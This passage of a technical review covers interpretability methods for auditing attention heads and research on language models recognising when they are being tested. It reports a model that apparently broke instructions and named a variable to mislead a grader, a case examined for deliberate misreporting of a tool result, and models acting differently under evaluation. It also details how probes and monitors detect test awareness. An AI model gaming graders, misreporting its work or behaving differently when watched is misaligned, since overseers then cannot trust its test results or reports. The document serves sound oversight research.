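Labels for heads are usually too neat. Oskin sorted each Mistral-7B head's attention outside the sinks into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token or to distant content. Only one head was close to performing a single operation, and the median head's main operation received 23% of that attention. A claim that a head reads the review notice should therefore specify the prompts and the behaviour, and it should pass these checks, roughly in order of cost:

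1. On the prompts used to study the head, the notice changes the behaviour and a filler sentence of the same length does not.
2. The head gives the notice more weight than it gives the filler in the same position, with the sinks left in the calculation. It does so for several wordings of the notice.
3. The vector that the head copies from the notice differs from the one it copies from the filler, and the difference pushes the answer in the right direction. A head whose influence passes through later layers can fail the second part and still matter, so the auditor should go on to the remaining checks.
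4. Ablating the head reduces the difference between the notice and filler prompts, and does so more than ablating random heads from the same layer.
5. Blocking only this head's attention to the notice produces most of the reduction seen in check 4. If it doesn't, the head may be getting the information from another position, and the auditor should patch positions to find it.
6. Patching the head's output from the notice prompt into the filler prompt reproduces a stated share of the effect. A head with a share of 5% may read the notice, but it leaves most of the effect unexplained.
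7. The auditor has repeated checks 4 to 6 with the other heads' attention patterns frozen, and reports both sets of results.
8. The results hold on prompts that played no part in choosing the head. When Oskin selected 16 heads that copy from distant text using half of the novels, and then again using the other half, 13 appeared in both selections.

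## Explaining why a head attends to a cue

A head can pass all of these checks without the auditor knowing why it attends to the review notice. It might respond to the idea of being checked, to the word "safety", or to any instruction from an operator. It might also do so only when the model is about to give medical advice. The reason determines what will happen when an operator rewrites the notice. QK attribution, which Kamath and colleagues developed at Anthropic, helps distinguish these explanations by splitting a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features.

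### Splitting a score into feature pairs

The method needs a sparse autoencoder for the layer that the head reads from. Let $f_m$ be the direction of feature $m$, and $z_{im}$ its activation at position $i$. The autoencoder approximates the residual-stream vectors at the current position $i$ and the earlier position $j$, leaving an error $\varepsilon$ at each:

$$x_i = \sum_m z_{im} f_m + b + \varepsilon_i \qquad x_j = \sum_n z_{jn} f_n + b + \varepsilon_j$$

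Here $b$ is a constant vector, the autoencoder's bias. The attention score is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j / \sqrt{d}$. Substituting the two sums and multiplying out gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n z_{im}\, z_{jn}\, \frac{f_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K f_n}{\sqrt{d}} + (\text{terms containing } b \text{ or } \varepsilon)$$

Each term in the double sum pairs a feature at the current position with one at the earlier position. The fraction, called the match strength, measures how well the head's QK circuit matches the two features. Multiplying it by the two activations gives the pair's contribution on this prompt. The contributions, bias terms and error terms add up exactly to the score.

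In this invented example for the pharmacist's question, two features are active where the answer forms and two are active at the notice. Activations are in brackets, and the last number in each product is the match strength.

| At the answer position | "People will review this" (3) | "Operator's instruction" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Giving medical advice" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.4 = 2.4 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
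| "Stating a fact" (1) | 1 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 1 × 2 × (−0.3) = −0.6 |

The four contributions sum to 2.5. If the bias and error terms add −0.5, the score is 2, the same as the notice's score in the first worked example. Most of the score comes from matching medical advice with review.

The auditor can test the table by removing the review feature from the notice's vector, but only where this head computes its key. This should lower the score by 2.7, to −0.7. If the other positions' scores stay at 1 and 0, the notice's attention weight should fall from 0.67 to about 0.12. Removing the medical-advice feature on the query side should lower the weight to about 0.11. So if the table is right, this head should mostly ignore the notice when a user asks about poetry.

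The bias terms can also be informative. If the term pairing the query-side bias with the review feature is large, the head tends to attend to signs of review whatever the model is doing. Kamath and colleagues found a similar term in heads that pick the answer to a multiple-choice question. These heads tended to attend to correct answers in general, and did so more strongly when the model was about to choose an option.

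A head can also attend to the same token for several reasons. When Claude Haiku 3.5 completed a second mention of "Aunt Mary" with "Sue", one group of feature pairs matched "Mary" with "the token after Mary". Another group matched names of aunts and uncles at both positions. Pairs that crossed the two groups contributed little. Saying only that the heads attend to an aunt's name would have left out the first group.

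Two design details complicate the calculation. Many models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so the match strength depends on how far apart the two tokens are. Some also rescale the residual stream before the head reads it, so the auditor has to replace that step with a linear approximation.

### From the score to the answer

A head's attention to the notice matters only if what the head copies affects the reply. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs to follow such effects through a model. The nodes of a graph are the features active on one prompt, the prompt's tokens, the likely outputs and the reconstruction errors. The features come from transcoders, networks trained to imitate the model's MLP layers using sparsely active features. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. Even a short prompt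 can produce millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts of the graph. The pruned graph typically has about a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour.

Ameisen and colleagues held the attention weights at their recorded values so that the effects would add up. The graph therefore shows what information moved between positions, but not why any head attended where it did. When they asked the model in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph showed that the answer "B" came mainly from the tokens following the letter B, but not how the model had picked that option over the other two. Similarly, an auditor who traced a warning back to the review notice would not learn from the graph why the heads attended to that notice.

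Kamath and colleagues address this by calculating a head loading, which measures how much each head carried an edge of the graph. For an edge from feature $s$ at position $j$ to feature $t$ at position $i$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

$$L_h = z_s\, z_t\, \big(f_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h f_s\big)\, a_{ij}^h$$

The bracket measures how strongly the head's OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature, and $a_{ij}^h$ is the head's attention weight. Suppose a review feature with activation 3 feeds a caution feature with activation 2. Head A has an attention weight of 0.67 on the notice but a link strength of only 0.1 between the two features, so its loading is 0.40. Head B has an attention weight of 0.2 and a link strength of 0.5, so its loading is 0.60. The auditor would therefore run QK attribution on head B first.

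This calculation works only if each edge crosses a single attention layer. If two features are ten layers apart and each layer has 32 heads, information can pass through any one of the heads or bypass them all at each layer, so there are about 1.5 quadrillion possible routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by training an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and linking only adjacent layers. But effects that pass through the MLP layers are then no longer linear, so those edges may hold only for the prompt under study.

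### Yes or no about a banana

Claude Haiku 3.5 answered "Yes" when Kamath and colleagues asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when they replaced "yellow" with "red". They found no clear evidence for the mechanism they had expected, in which the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question.

Tracing back from "Yes" led to a feature for plausible properties of things, and tracing back from "No" led to one for discordant statements. Both features received strong input from the word "banana", mostly from general noun features, and the small differences between the two prompts did not explain why the answers differed. However, one group of heads, which the researchers call concordance heads, carried the input in the yellow prompt, while another group, the discordance heads, carried it in the red prompt.

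QK attribution showed that a yellow feature at the colour word, paired with banana features, raised the concordance heads' attention scores and lowered those of the discordance heads. A red feature did the opposite. The model in effect compared the colour with the fruit within the attention scores, and the group of heads that attended to "banana" determined which feature became active next.

To test this, the researchers changed only the query-side input to these heads on the yellow prompt, strengthening one red feature and weakening one yellow feature. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No" even at moderate strengths. Scaling up the output of a single head could also change the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took a larger change than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance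 heads. The researchers suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different property, while one mismatch is enough for the model to reject a statement.

The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", again with no clear sign that the model calculated the sum first. A feature for numbers spaced five apart was active at "23", and it matched the "5" and mismatched the "6".

The interventions are good evidence that these heads can control the answer, because changing the features that QK attribution had identified moved attention as predicted. But the interventions cover a few short questions in one model, and the researchers do not know how many kinds of property the heads can check. The experiment still matters for audits because looking at which heads attended revealed a signal, while analyzing the copied features revealed little. If a model detects that the pharmacist's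 opinion conflicts with what it learned in training, the conflict might also show up in which heads attend.

### Competition between positions

QK attribution explains the score for one pair of positions, but a head's attention weight also depends on the scores of all other positions. Kamath and colleagues list this among the method's limits. They can split the score at every position, including the feature pairs that lower it, but they have to search for important suppressing effects by hand. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could attend to one thing if it is present and to another if it isn't, just by scoring the first higher. An auditor who looks at one pair of positions at a time would miss this.

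Comparing two positions is easier. Dividing one softmax weight by another cancels the sum over all positions, which leaves

$$\ln \frac{a_{ij}}{a_{im}} = s_{ij} - s_{im}$$

In the worked example, the notice's weight is 2.72 times the opinion's because its score is 1 higher. The auditor can explain that ratio by subtracting the opinion's feature-pair contributions from the notice's. If a head usually attends to a sink, the auditor should compare the notice with the sink, because the notice may have gained attention when something lowered the sink's score.

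### Errors that hide the source

Error nodes have no incoming edges in an attribution graph, so an auditor who reaches one cannot trace the effect any further back. In the multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues found that features for "correct answer" directed the heads' attention, but error nodes prevented them from finding out how the model had computed those features. Ameisen and colleagues had more trouble explaining why the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to anything in the request.

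They had trained the transcoder on text unlike that request. Many cues an auditor might look for are also unusual, especially instructions that an attacker has disguised, so errors may be largest where an auditor most needs an explanation. One measure of the problem is the replacement score, the share of the prompt tokens' influence on the output that bypasses error nodes. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a new way of training transcoders raised this score modestly, by an average of 0.04 over 100 prompts, compared with a per-layer version with the same number of active features.

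For QK attribution, the auditor should report the error terms separately, because large terms with opposite signs can cancel when summed. In the invented example, the bias and error terms added up to −0.5. If they consisted of +4 and −4.5, the four feature pairs would explain the score poorly even though the total is small.

A graph with small errors can still describe the wrong mechanism, because a transcoder may compute a layer's output differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by making the same changes to the original model and to the version built from transcoders. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The auditor therefore has to confirm a path by changing its features in the original model.

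### The same head on other text

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, a tool that shows where a head attends across a large collection of text. It can also run QK attribution, and a matching attribution for the OV circuit, on any pair of positions. Their results suggest that labels for a head are often too narrow when they are based on a few similar prompts.

One head links the parts of split years, the parts of split words, and successive line breaks. Its query, key and output vectors formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, so the behaviours differed internally as well as in their visible tokens. But even a correct attribution did not fully describe the behaviour with years. The tokeniser splits every year from 1000 to 1999 after the first digit, and QK attribution matched that "1" with the three digits that follow. When the researchers tried one year after another in the same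 sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. This cutoff had not shown up in the attention patterns or the attributions. Similarly, a head that matches "medical advice" with "people will review this" might not respond to a notice about regulators or inspectors, and only testing those wordings would show whether it does.

A second head had seemed to specialise in multiple-choice questions. Kamath and colleagues had changed the model's answer by suppressing the "correct answer" features at option B and adding them at another option. Luger and colleagues looked at the ordinary text on which this head was most active and found no multiple-choice questions among the top examples. The head seemed to find whatever content the model had marked as relevant and was about to repeat, for example in a dialogue or in code for classifying sentiment.

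The researchers found the connection by multiplying features by the head's key matrix. Features that were almost perpendicular in the residual stream ended up close together, so the head treats them as similar. Comparing the features' labels would not have shown the connection, because different features were active in each setting. The researchers' best guess, based on a handful of examples, is that the head has one general function.

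A third head attends to items that do not belong. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as being in one country, although one was elsewhere. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. The head's query and key matrices reverse the relation between a country and its cities. In the residual stream, a country's vector points slightly towards those of its own cities (average cosine similarity +0.17), but the head's query for the country points away from its keys for those cities (−0.47).

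This is also the head that attended from "Ivory" to the word "a" in a text about Zambia. In the QK attribution, the strongest pair was an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambia feature. The researchers then looked for heads that attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity earlier in the text, and found one that had copied the Zambia features from that name to "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.10, almost as much as replacing it with "Zambia" had.

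Those swaps support the explanation, but it is incomplete. When each of the other 51 African countries replaced "Ivory Coast", the median attention was 0.27. If being a different country from Zambia were enough, most of these values should have been near 0.87, so something else about "Ivory Coast" must have contributed. The researchers also found that many ordinary examples for this head did not fit the pattern from their city sentences.

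A head that attends to the review notice in test prompts might also attend to any instruction the model is about to follow. A monitor based on the head's attention would then raise false alarms in ordinary conversations. Before labelling the head, the auditor should check where it attends most strongly in general text, state a rule for when it attends, and test the rule on new prompts.

Some researchers are trying to replace heads with more specific units. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Lorsa, a trained replacement for attention layers. Its units are meant to separate behaviours that share a head and combine those spread over several heads. Luger and colleagues expect this to help with both problems, but note that each unit writes in only one direction. A broad behaviour such as copying earlier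 text can therefore end up divided among many units.

### Two sources for one number

When two parts of a context favour different answers, an attribution graph can show which had more influence. In one example, the rigged calculation tool returned 492, but Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, an initial analysis found active features related to bugs and deception, so the company investigated whether the model was misreporting on purpose. The model also had an opportunity to do so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that the system prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user but told the model to report them accurately.

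The graph contained two competing paths to the answer. One came from a feature for numbers ending in 92, which was active on the tool's output. The other, stronger path came from a feature for numbers ending in 91, which was active on the user's question, where the model had stored its own answer. Features for deception and false information became active only after the model wrote 491.

Anthropic concludes that the number came from the model's earlier calculation, not from an intention to deceive, and that the model then noticed the discrepancy. When researchers let the model continue the conversation as the user, it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?", which supports the second conclusion.

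The evidence about the source of the number is stronger than the evidence about intent. The graph explains why the model reported 491 instead of 492, but the model also described 491 as the tool's output. The deception features appear late, which suggests that the model had not planned to do so, though the feature dictionary may lack a feature that would show such a plan. An auditor can also test the claim about the source directly by suppressing the "ends in 91" feature at the question, which should make the model more likely to report 492.

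Fraser-Taliente and colleagues formed the hypothesis of an earlier calculation from written descriptions of the model's activations, then used the graph to check it. Starting with the descriptions can save work, because building and reading a graph takes considerable effort. In the pharmacist's case, an auditor could likewise use a graph to compare the paths to "safe" from the opinion, the web page and the drug names. A strong path from the drug names alone would suggest that the model learned the falsehood in training.

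### A method without a feature dictionary

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, describe a method that needs no autoencoder. The auditor chooses a property and collects the head's query vectors $q$, along with key vectors from positions that have the property ($k_+$) and positions that lack it ($k_-$). The contrastive covariance is the difference between two averages:

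$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q\,k_+^\top] - \mathbb{E}[q\,k_-^\top]$$

Singular value decomposition splits $\Delta C$ into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys. The auditor keeps the strongest pairs, enough to account for 99% of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. These pairs describe how the head matches the chosen property.

Lee and colleagues first tested this method on small attention heads that they had trained to match two known variables. The method found the right number of dimensions for each variable as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. When it had too few, the variables shared dimensions, and the method could no longer separate them cleanly.

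They then applied the method to the open models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Some heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. Swapping the category components of a fruit's key and an animal's key, for example, shifted attention from the fruit to the animal. Swapping random components of the same size shifted it much less. Some attention stayed where it was, so the heads must also have used features that the method had not captured.

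In a second task, the prompt listed which object was in which box and then asked about one object. The method separated two ways of finding the right box. One used the object's place in the list and took up two or three dimensions, and the other used the object's identity and took up nine or ten. Changing either one alone moved some of the attention, and changing both moved most of it.

To apply this to the review notice, an auditor could take queries from the position where the answer forms, positive keys from the notice, and negative keys from a filler sentence in the same place. The result needs careful reading. If the queries vary independently of the keys, the formula reduces to

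$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q]\,\big(\mathbb{E}[k_+] - \mathbb{E}[k_-]\big)^\top$$

This matrix always has a single pair of directions, so finding only one pair would not show that the head treats review as a single concept. The key direction would also include every other average difference between the notice and the filler, such as tone, so the auditor should use many versions of both. Comparing medical questions with questions on other subjects would show whether the head's query matters.

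The auditor can also use the directions to split each attention score into a part due to the chosen property and an unexplained remainder. If two properties share a direction, the shared part is credited to whichever property the auditor removes first. Because the auditor has to name the property in advance, the method can only test cues the auditor already suspects. These experiments measured how the swaps changed attention, so an audit would also have to measure whether the model's answers change.

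### Running these methods on a cue

For all of these methods, an outside auditor needs either the model's weights or help from the developer. Contrastive covariance requires the least preparation, because the auditor only has to record queries and keys on a few thousand prompts. QK attribution also needs a feature dictionary for each layer of interest, and head loadings need one for every layer along the path. Training these dictionaries is a large project. Ameisen and colleagues used up to 30 million features for Claude Haiku 3.5.

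Ready-made tools exist for some small models. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia, a public website for studying model features, could generate graphs with Lorsa units for Qwen3-1.7B. For each unit, the site lists the feature pairs that contributed most to its attention. An auditor should first check that a model this small responds to the cue at all, and should not assume that a larger model uses the same mechanism. The HeadVis interface is also public, but to use it on another model, the auditor has to write the software that computes the attention patterns and attributions.

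The prompts should be the matched pairs from the behavioural test, with the notice and the filler taking up the same number of tokens. The auditor needs a graph for each version, because by default a graph includes only active features. If a notice makes a model refuse less often by suppressing a refusal feature, that feature will appear only in the graph for the filler version. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented name. Features for "can't answer" were active for the invented name but suppressed for Michael Jordan.

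Adding up the contributions of related features is also safer than looking for a single "test" feature. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude Haiku 3.5 completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A concept such as "people will review this" could similarly be spread over many features, each making a small contribution.

Once the auditor has a group of features and a set of heads with high loadings, the main test is to remove those features from the notice only where these heads compute their keys, then measure the heads' attention and the rate of warnings. The auditor repeats the test with random features of similar size and with new wordings of the notice. If the notice raises the rate of warnings by seven points and the edit removes six of them, the feature pairs explain most of the effect. If the heads stop attending to the notice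 but the rate falls by only one point, the feature pairs explain the heads' attention but not most of the increase in warnings.

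## Cues of being tested

Developers now acknowledge that evaluation awareness complicates the safety testing of their own models. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI cautions that finding no failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should interpret such results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness. Transformer, an online publication about AI, reports that Astra's written reasoning mentioned evaluation much more often than that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were therefore not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case from an Anthropic system card in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment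 because the model mentioned being tested so often.

How often a model mentions a test is a poor measure of how often it recognises one. According to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially in unusual scenarios. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites the same model's system card for a rate that rose from 20% to 80% over training. It also notes that models without written reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but don't obviously behave as if they were unaware of them.

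### Asking a model whether a transcript is a test

Li and colleagues test whether models can recognize evaluations. They show a model a finished transcript, ask it up to five questions about whether the transcript came from an evaluation or from real use, and score the transcript by the share of answers that choose evaluation. They use 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. An AUROC of 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 1 is perfect separation. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of three commercial families scored highest in its family.

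These scores also depend on the choice of questions and the style of the transcripts, which have little to do with the model's ability. Questions that work well for one model can give near-chance results on another, so Li and colleagues select them separately for each model. When six models judged real coding conversations that they and the others had produced, all six rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, and the effect remained even when the judging model regenerated as many as nine of the last messages. An auditor who compares one model's test transcripts with another model's real transcripts may therefore be measuring recognition of a writing style.

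### Which details look like a test

In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) looked for the details that smaller models rely on. They asked six open models to classify prompts as coming from a test or from real use, and to explain their answers step by step. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, then sorted the explanations. The three smallest models almost always cited formatting, such as lettered answer options, or artificial details, such as mock names. The larger models more often recognised a known benchmark or reasoned about the purpose of the prompt.

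The second experiment applied integrated gradients to Phi-3 Mini and the larger Phi-3 Medium. An AI model wrote 300 prompts in contrasting styles. In one, a developer of a travel diary asks which city to record for a user who has just landed in Kyoto. Its test-like counterpart is an instruction to process a record, and it refers to a conference in "Exampleville". The Phi-3 models had to answer with one word, "Evaluation" or "Deployment". Singh and Chaudhary attributed the difference between the two words' scores to the prompt's tokens, using vectors of zeros as the baseline and 50 steps along the path. They discarded the attribution given to their own instructions.

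The signal was more concentrated in the smaller of the two models. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of it in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in Phi-3 Medium. Singh and Chaudhary conclude that larger models move from spotting particular phrases to interpreting the whole context, but a model could also spread the signal over many formatting tokens, such as the brackets and labels of four answer options. The only signs of a test in the test-like prompts were formatting and artificial details, so the prompts could not show whether either model relied on anything subtler. The scores were also computed against a baseline of zeros, which resembles no real prompt.

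Singh and Chaudhary compiled phrases with high and low scores into a dictionary and had a language model use it to rewrite 200 prompts that the models had confidently classified as tests. This tested the scores less directly than deleting the highest-scoring tokens would have. The researchers also steered the models away from evaluation awareness by subtracting a vector in the four layers where a probe worked best. The table gives the flip rate, the share of prompts that a model then classified as real use. The first two columns of figures come from the models' explanations in the first experiment.

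| Model | Cited format or artificial details | Cited a benchmark or the prompt's purpose | Flips from steering | Flips from rewriting | Flips from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 96.0% | 1.5% | 17.5% | 46.5% | 66.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 90.0% | 4.5% | 23.5% | 59.5% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.0% | 4.5% | 15.5% | 56.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 69.5% | 16.0% | 25.5% | 39.0% | 63.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 32.5% | 39.0% | 40.5% | 70.5% |
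| Phi-3 Medium | 60.0% | 37.0% | 41.0% | 48.0% | 78.0% |

Rewriting worked somewhat better on the three smaller models, averaging 54% against 42.5%, while steering worked better on the larger ones, with 35% against 19%. This fits the idea that small models depend more on wording, but the rewriting changed much more than the high-scoring phrases. The rewriting model had instructions to make each prompt sound like real use, and it turned a bare request for sentiment analysis into a message from a customer-service employee named Alex. A model that changed its answer may therefore have correctly classified a different text. The comparison also lacked a random steering vector, so it is unclear how many of the steering flips came from general disruption.

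A flip means that the model classified the prompt differently, which doesn't show that it would carry out the task differently. Classifying a prompt on request also differs from noticing a test unprompted, because the request itself suggests that the prompt might be a test. The request in this study also included an instruction to point out "specific structural or semantic evidence", which invites remarks about formatting. A model that can name lettered options as a sign of a test may never consider whether it is being tested when it simply answers the question. To find out whether formatting affects the model's conduct, an auditor would present the same harmful requests with lettered options and in ordinary prose, and compare the refusal rates.

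### What probes recover

Probes avoid raising the question because they read activations while the model processes an ordinary prompt. Jord Nguyen and colleagues published the first such study of evaluation awareness in 2025, on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, according to Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. The usual probe is a difference of averages. The researcher takes $n$ pairs of prompts, one of which announces a test, and calculates a direction at layer $\ell$:

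$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a_\ell(x_i^{\text{test}}) - a_\ell(x_i^{\text{real}})\big)$$

Here $a_\ell(x)$ is the activation at that layer for prompt $x$. The probe scores a new prompt by how far its activation points along $v_\ell$, and researchers calculate the AUROC of these scores on prompts from known tests and real use.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied this method to 15 models and reported that the signal grows with model size, following a power law. Manek tested that claim with more sizes per family and found no such pattern. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the best AUROC rose from 0.711 in the smallest model to 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and partly recovered in larger models. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.756 to 0.586 as model size increased.

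Manek's main finding is that the probe works best at a much earlier layer in the largest Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models than in the smallest. In Qwen 2.5, this layer was about 96% of the way through the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but only 2% to 3% of the way through those with 14 and 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it was 89% and 98% of the way through the two smaller models and 30% through the largest. In both Llama 3.2 models, it was in the middle. Manek tentatively suggests that small models need many layers to make surface cues separable, while large ones represent the distinction as a property of the whole prompt.

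For the largest Qwen models, the simpler and more likely explanation is that the probe responds to the words in the prompt. By Manek's definition of depth, the peak in the 14-billion-parameter model falls at the input to the first of its 48 layers. No attention head has moved information between positions yet, so each vector reflects only its own token. Manek averages the probe's readings over all the tokens in a prompt, so this probe can respond only to which words the prompt contains and how often. It cannot be detecting the model's recognition of a test, because no layer has processed the prompt yet.

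Manek also asked the same models directly whether each prompt came from a test. The models' answers and the probes were not good substitutes for each other. The probe for Llama 3.2 1B had the highest AUROC, 0.873, but the model's answers were right 50.8% of the time, and only 60% of them were usable. Gemma 2 2B had a probe AUROC of 0.756 and answered 77% correctly.

### The format objection

Collections of test prompts differ from ordinary requests in ways unrelated to testing, such as format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the effects of a prompt's format and its origin in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained in the usual way, by contrasting benchmark questions with casual user requests, labelled 98.8% of benchmark questions as tests. It also labelled 94.5% of user requests as tests after another model had rewritten them as multiple-choice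 questions or structured word problems that didn't mention a test. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone without the structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the layout.

Training on all four combinations of format and origin reduced the error on the rewritten requests to 7.2%, and the new probe labelled every casual test prompt as a test. Devbunova takes this as a sign that probes can learn the context once format no longer predicts the label. But the casual test prompts were all opening lines from one dataset of dialogues, and these lines need not contain any sign of a test, so the probe may have learned to recognise the dataset. A stronger check would use casual test prompts from a source not used in training.

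*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* reports that a classifier that only counts words can also separate the test items from the other prompts in the set of 400 on which Manek and others scored their probes, with an AUROC of 0.993. The test items are multiple-choice questions about the model's situation, while the others are real requests to write or explain something. To measure how well a meaningless direction could score, the researcher scrambled the labels for which prompt in each training pair was the test. For four Qwen models, the resulting directions scored 70% to 116% as far from chance as the published probes.

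The wording that announces the test is another source of error. Across the same paper's 36 pairs of wordings, the correlation between score and model size could change sign. Two directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different pairs. Differences between the four models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. Even if models differ as much as published results suggest, a reliable comparison would take about nine pairs of wordings, whereas current studies use one.

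This analysis weakens the evidence for Manek's depth shift. When the researcher resampled the prompts, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the model's depth, and in one case across 83%, because many layers performed almost equally well. The earlier claim that the signal grows with model size was less affected, since correcting for the choice of the best layer lowered the correlation only from 0.60 to 0.56. However, a more demanding check with scrambled labels would have required new runs on all 15 models.

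A probe that detects format may still be useful in an audit. If a model refuses more often when a question has lettered options, format is a cue that affects its behavior, whether or not the model associates format with testing. But it would be a mistake to call the probe's signal test recognition, because a format detector would miss a test written in ordinary prose and wrongly flag a teacher's request for help with a quiz.

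### Representation, mention and steering

Heidari and colleagues compared what six open models represent, what their outputs mention and what steering changes. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in phrases such as "You are talking to a real user". At the best layer, every probe separated prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from real requests with an AUROC above 0.7, and random directions did not. The matched training pairs make it less likely that a probe's direction encodes format. But the benchmark and the real requests still differ in topic, style and length, so a direction that picks up any of these could score well.

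The models rarely mentioned a test. Heidari and colleagues had another model grade 3,000 answers from each model for signs of evaluation awareness, on a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (deliberate adaptation). At least 93.9% of every model's answers scored 0. The probe's reading hardly predicted which prompts led a model to mention a test. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model and layer, and in four of the six models even the best layer did no better than random directions.

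This looks like strong evidence that representation and mention are separate, but the correlation could not have been large. If a share $p$ of answers mentions a test and the probe ranks all of them above the rest, the rank correlation is only

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

For Qwen3-32B, where about 5% of answers had a score above 0, a perfect probe would have reached 0.39, and the observed value was 0.188. For Nemotron3-49B, where only 0.17% of answers did, a perfect probe would have reached about 0.07. An AUROC for mentions would have been more informative, because it doesn't shrink when mentions are rare. The comparison with random directions doesn't have this problem, and it suggests any link is weak.

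Steering towards the evaluation side of the direction made some models mention tests more. The average grade rose by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The results for Qwen3-32B were irregular, and many settings produced empty answers. Since the vector comes from prompts that mention an evaluator, it may simply make evaluation a more likely topic. These experiments don't show that the models behaved differently because they thought they were being tested.

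The open training history of the Olmo models shows when the signal appears. The base models, which had only learned to predict text, already separated the two kinds of prompt to some extent. Fine-tuning on example answers strengthened the separation and changed the direction, which then stayed almost the same through later training. Steering became more effective at each stage in the 7-billion-parameter model, but in the 32-billion-parameter model it had its largest effect at the base stage. Heidari and colleagues report the increase in their abstract without limiting it to the smaller model.

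Li and colleagues cite several studies in which steering or ablating awareness-related directions changed safety-relevant behaviour, including Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem steered open reasoning models towards or away from awareness of a test. Greater awareness made some models more willing to comply with harmful requests and others less willing. A model that thinks it is being tested might refuse because it expects a grader to reward caution, or comply because nothing it does in a simulation can hurt anyone. Jonnalagadda's note about evaluation also increased refusals in one model and reduced them in another.

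Awareness of being tested does not always improve a model's safety score, so an auditor has to measure its effect on each model and behaviour before correcting the score. This requires steering the model towards more awareness and towards less, and comparing the effect with that of random vectors of the same size. If less awareness leads to more harmful answers, the original score was probably too favourable. If it leads to fewer, the test may have made the model look worse than it is.

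### Reading awareness in written descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness with natural language autoencoders, pairs of models that turn an activation into a written description and back. Unlike a probe, which can find only the property its maker chose, these descriptions can include something the auditor did not think to look for. In one training transcript, for example, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro against instructions and added a variable named "No_macro_used=True". The descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about how to mislead a grader, which it had not mentioned in its output.

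Training an autoencoder of this kind starts with copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first fine-tuned both copies on summaries of text, because otherwise the describing model produced nonsense. Reinforcement learning then rewarded descriptions from which the second model could rebuild the activation. The researchers measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

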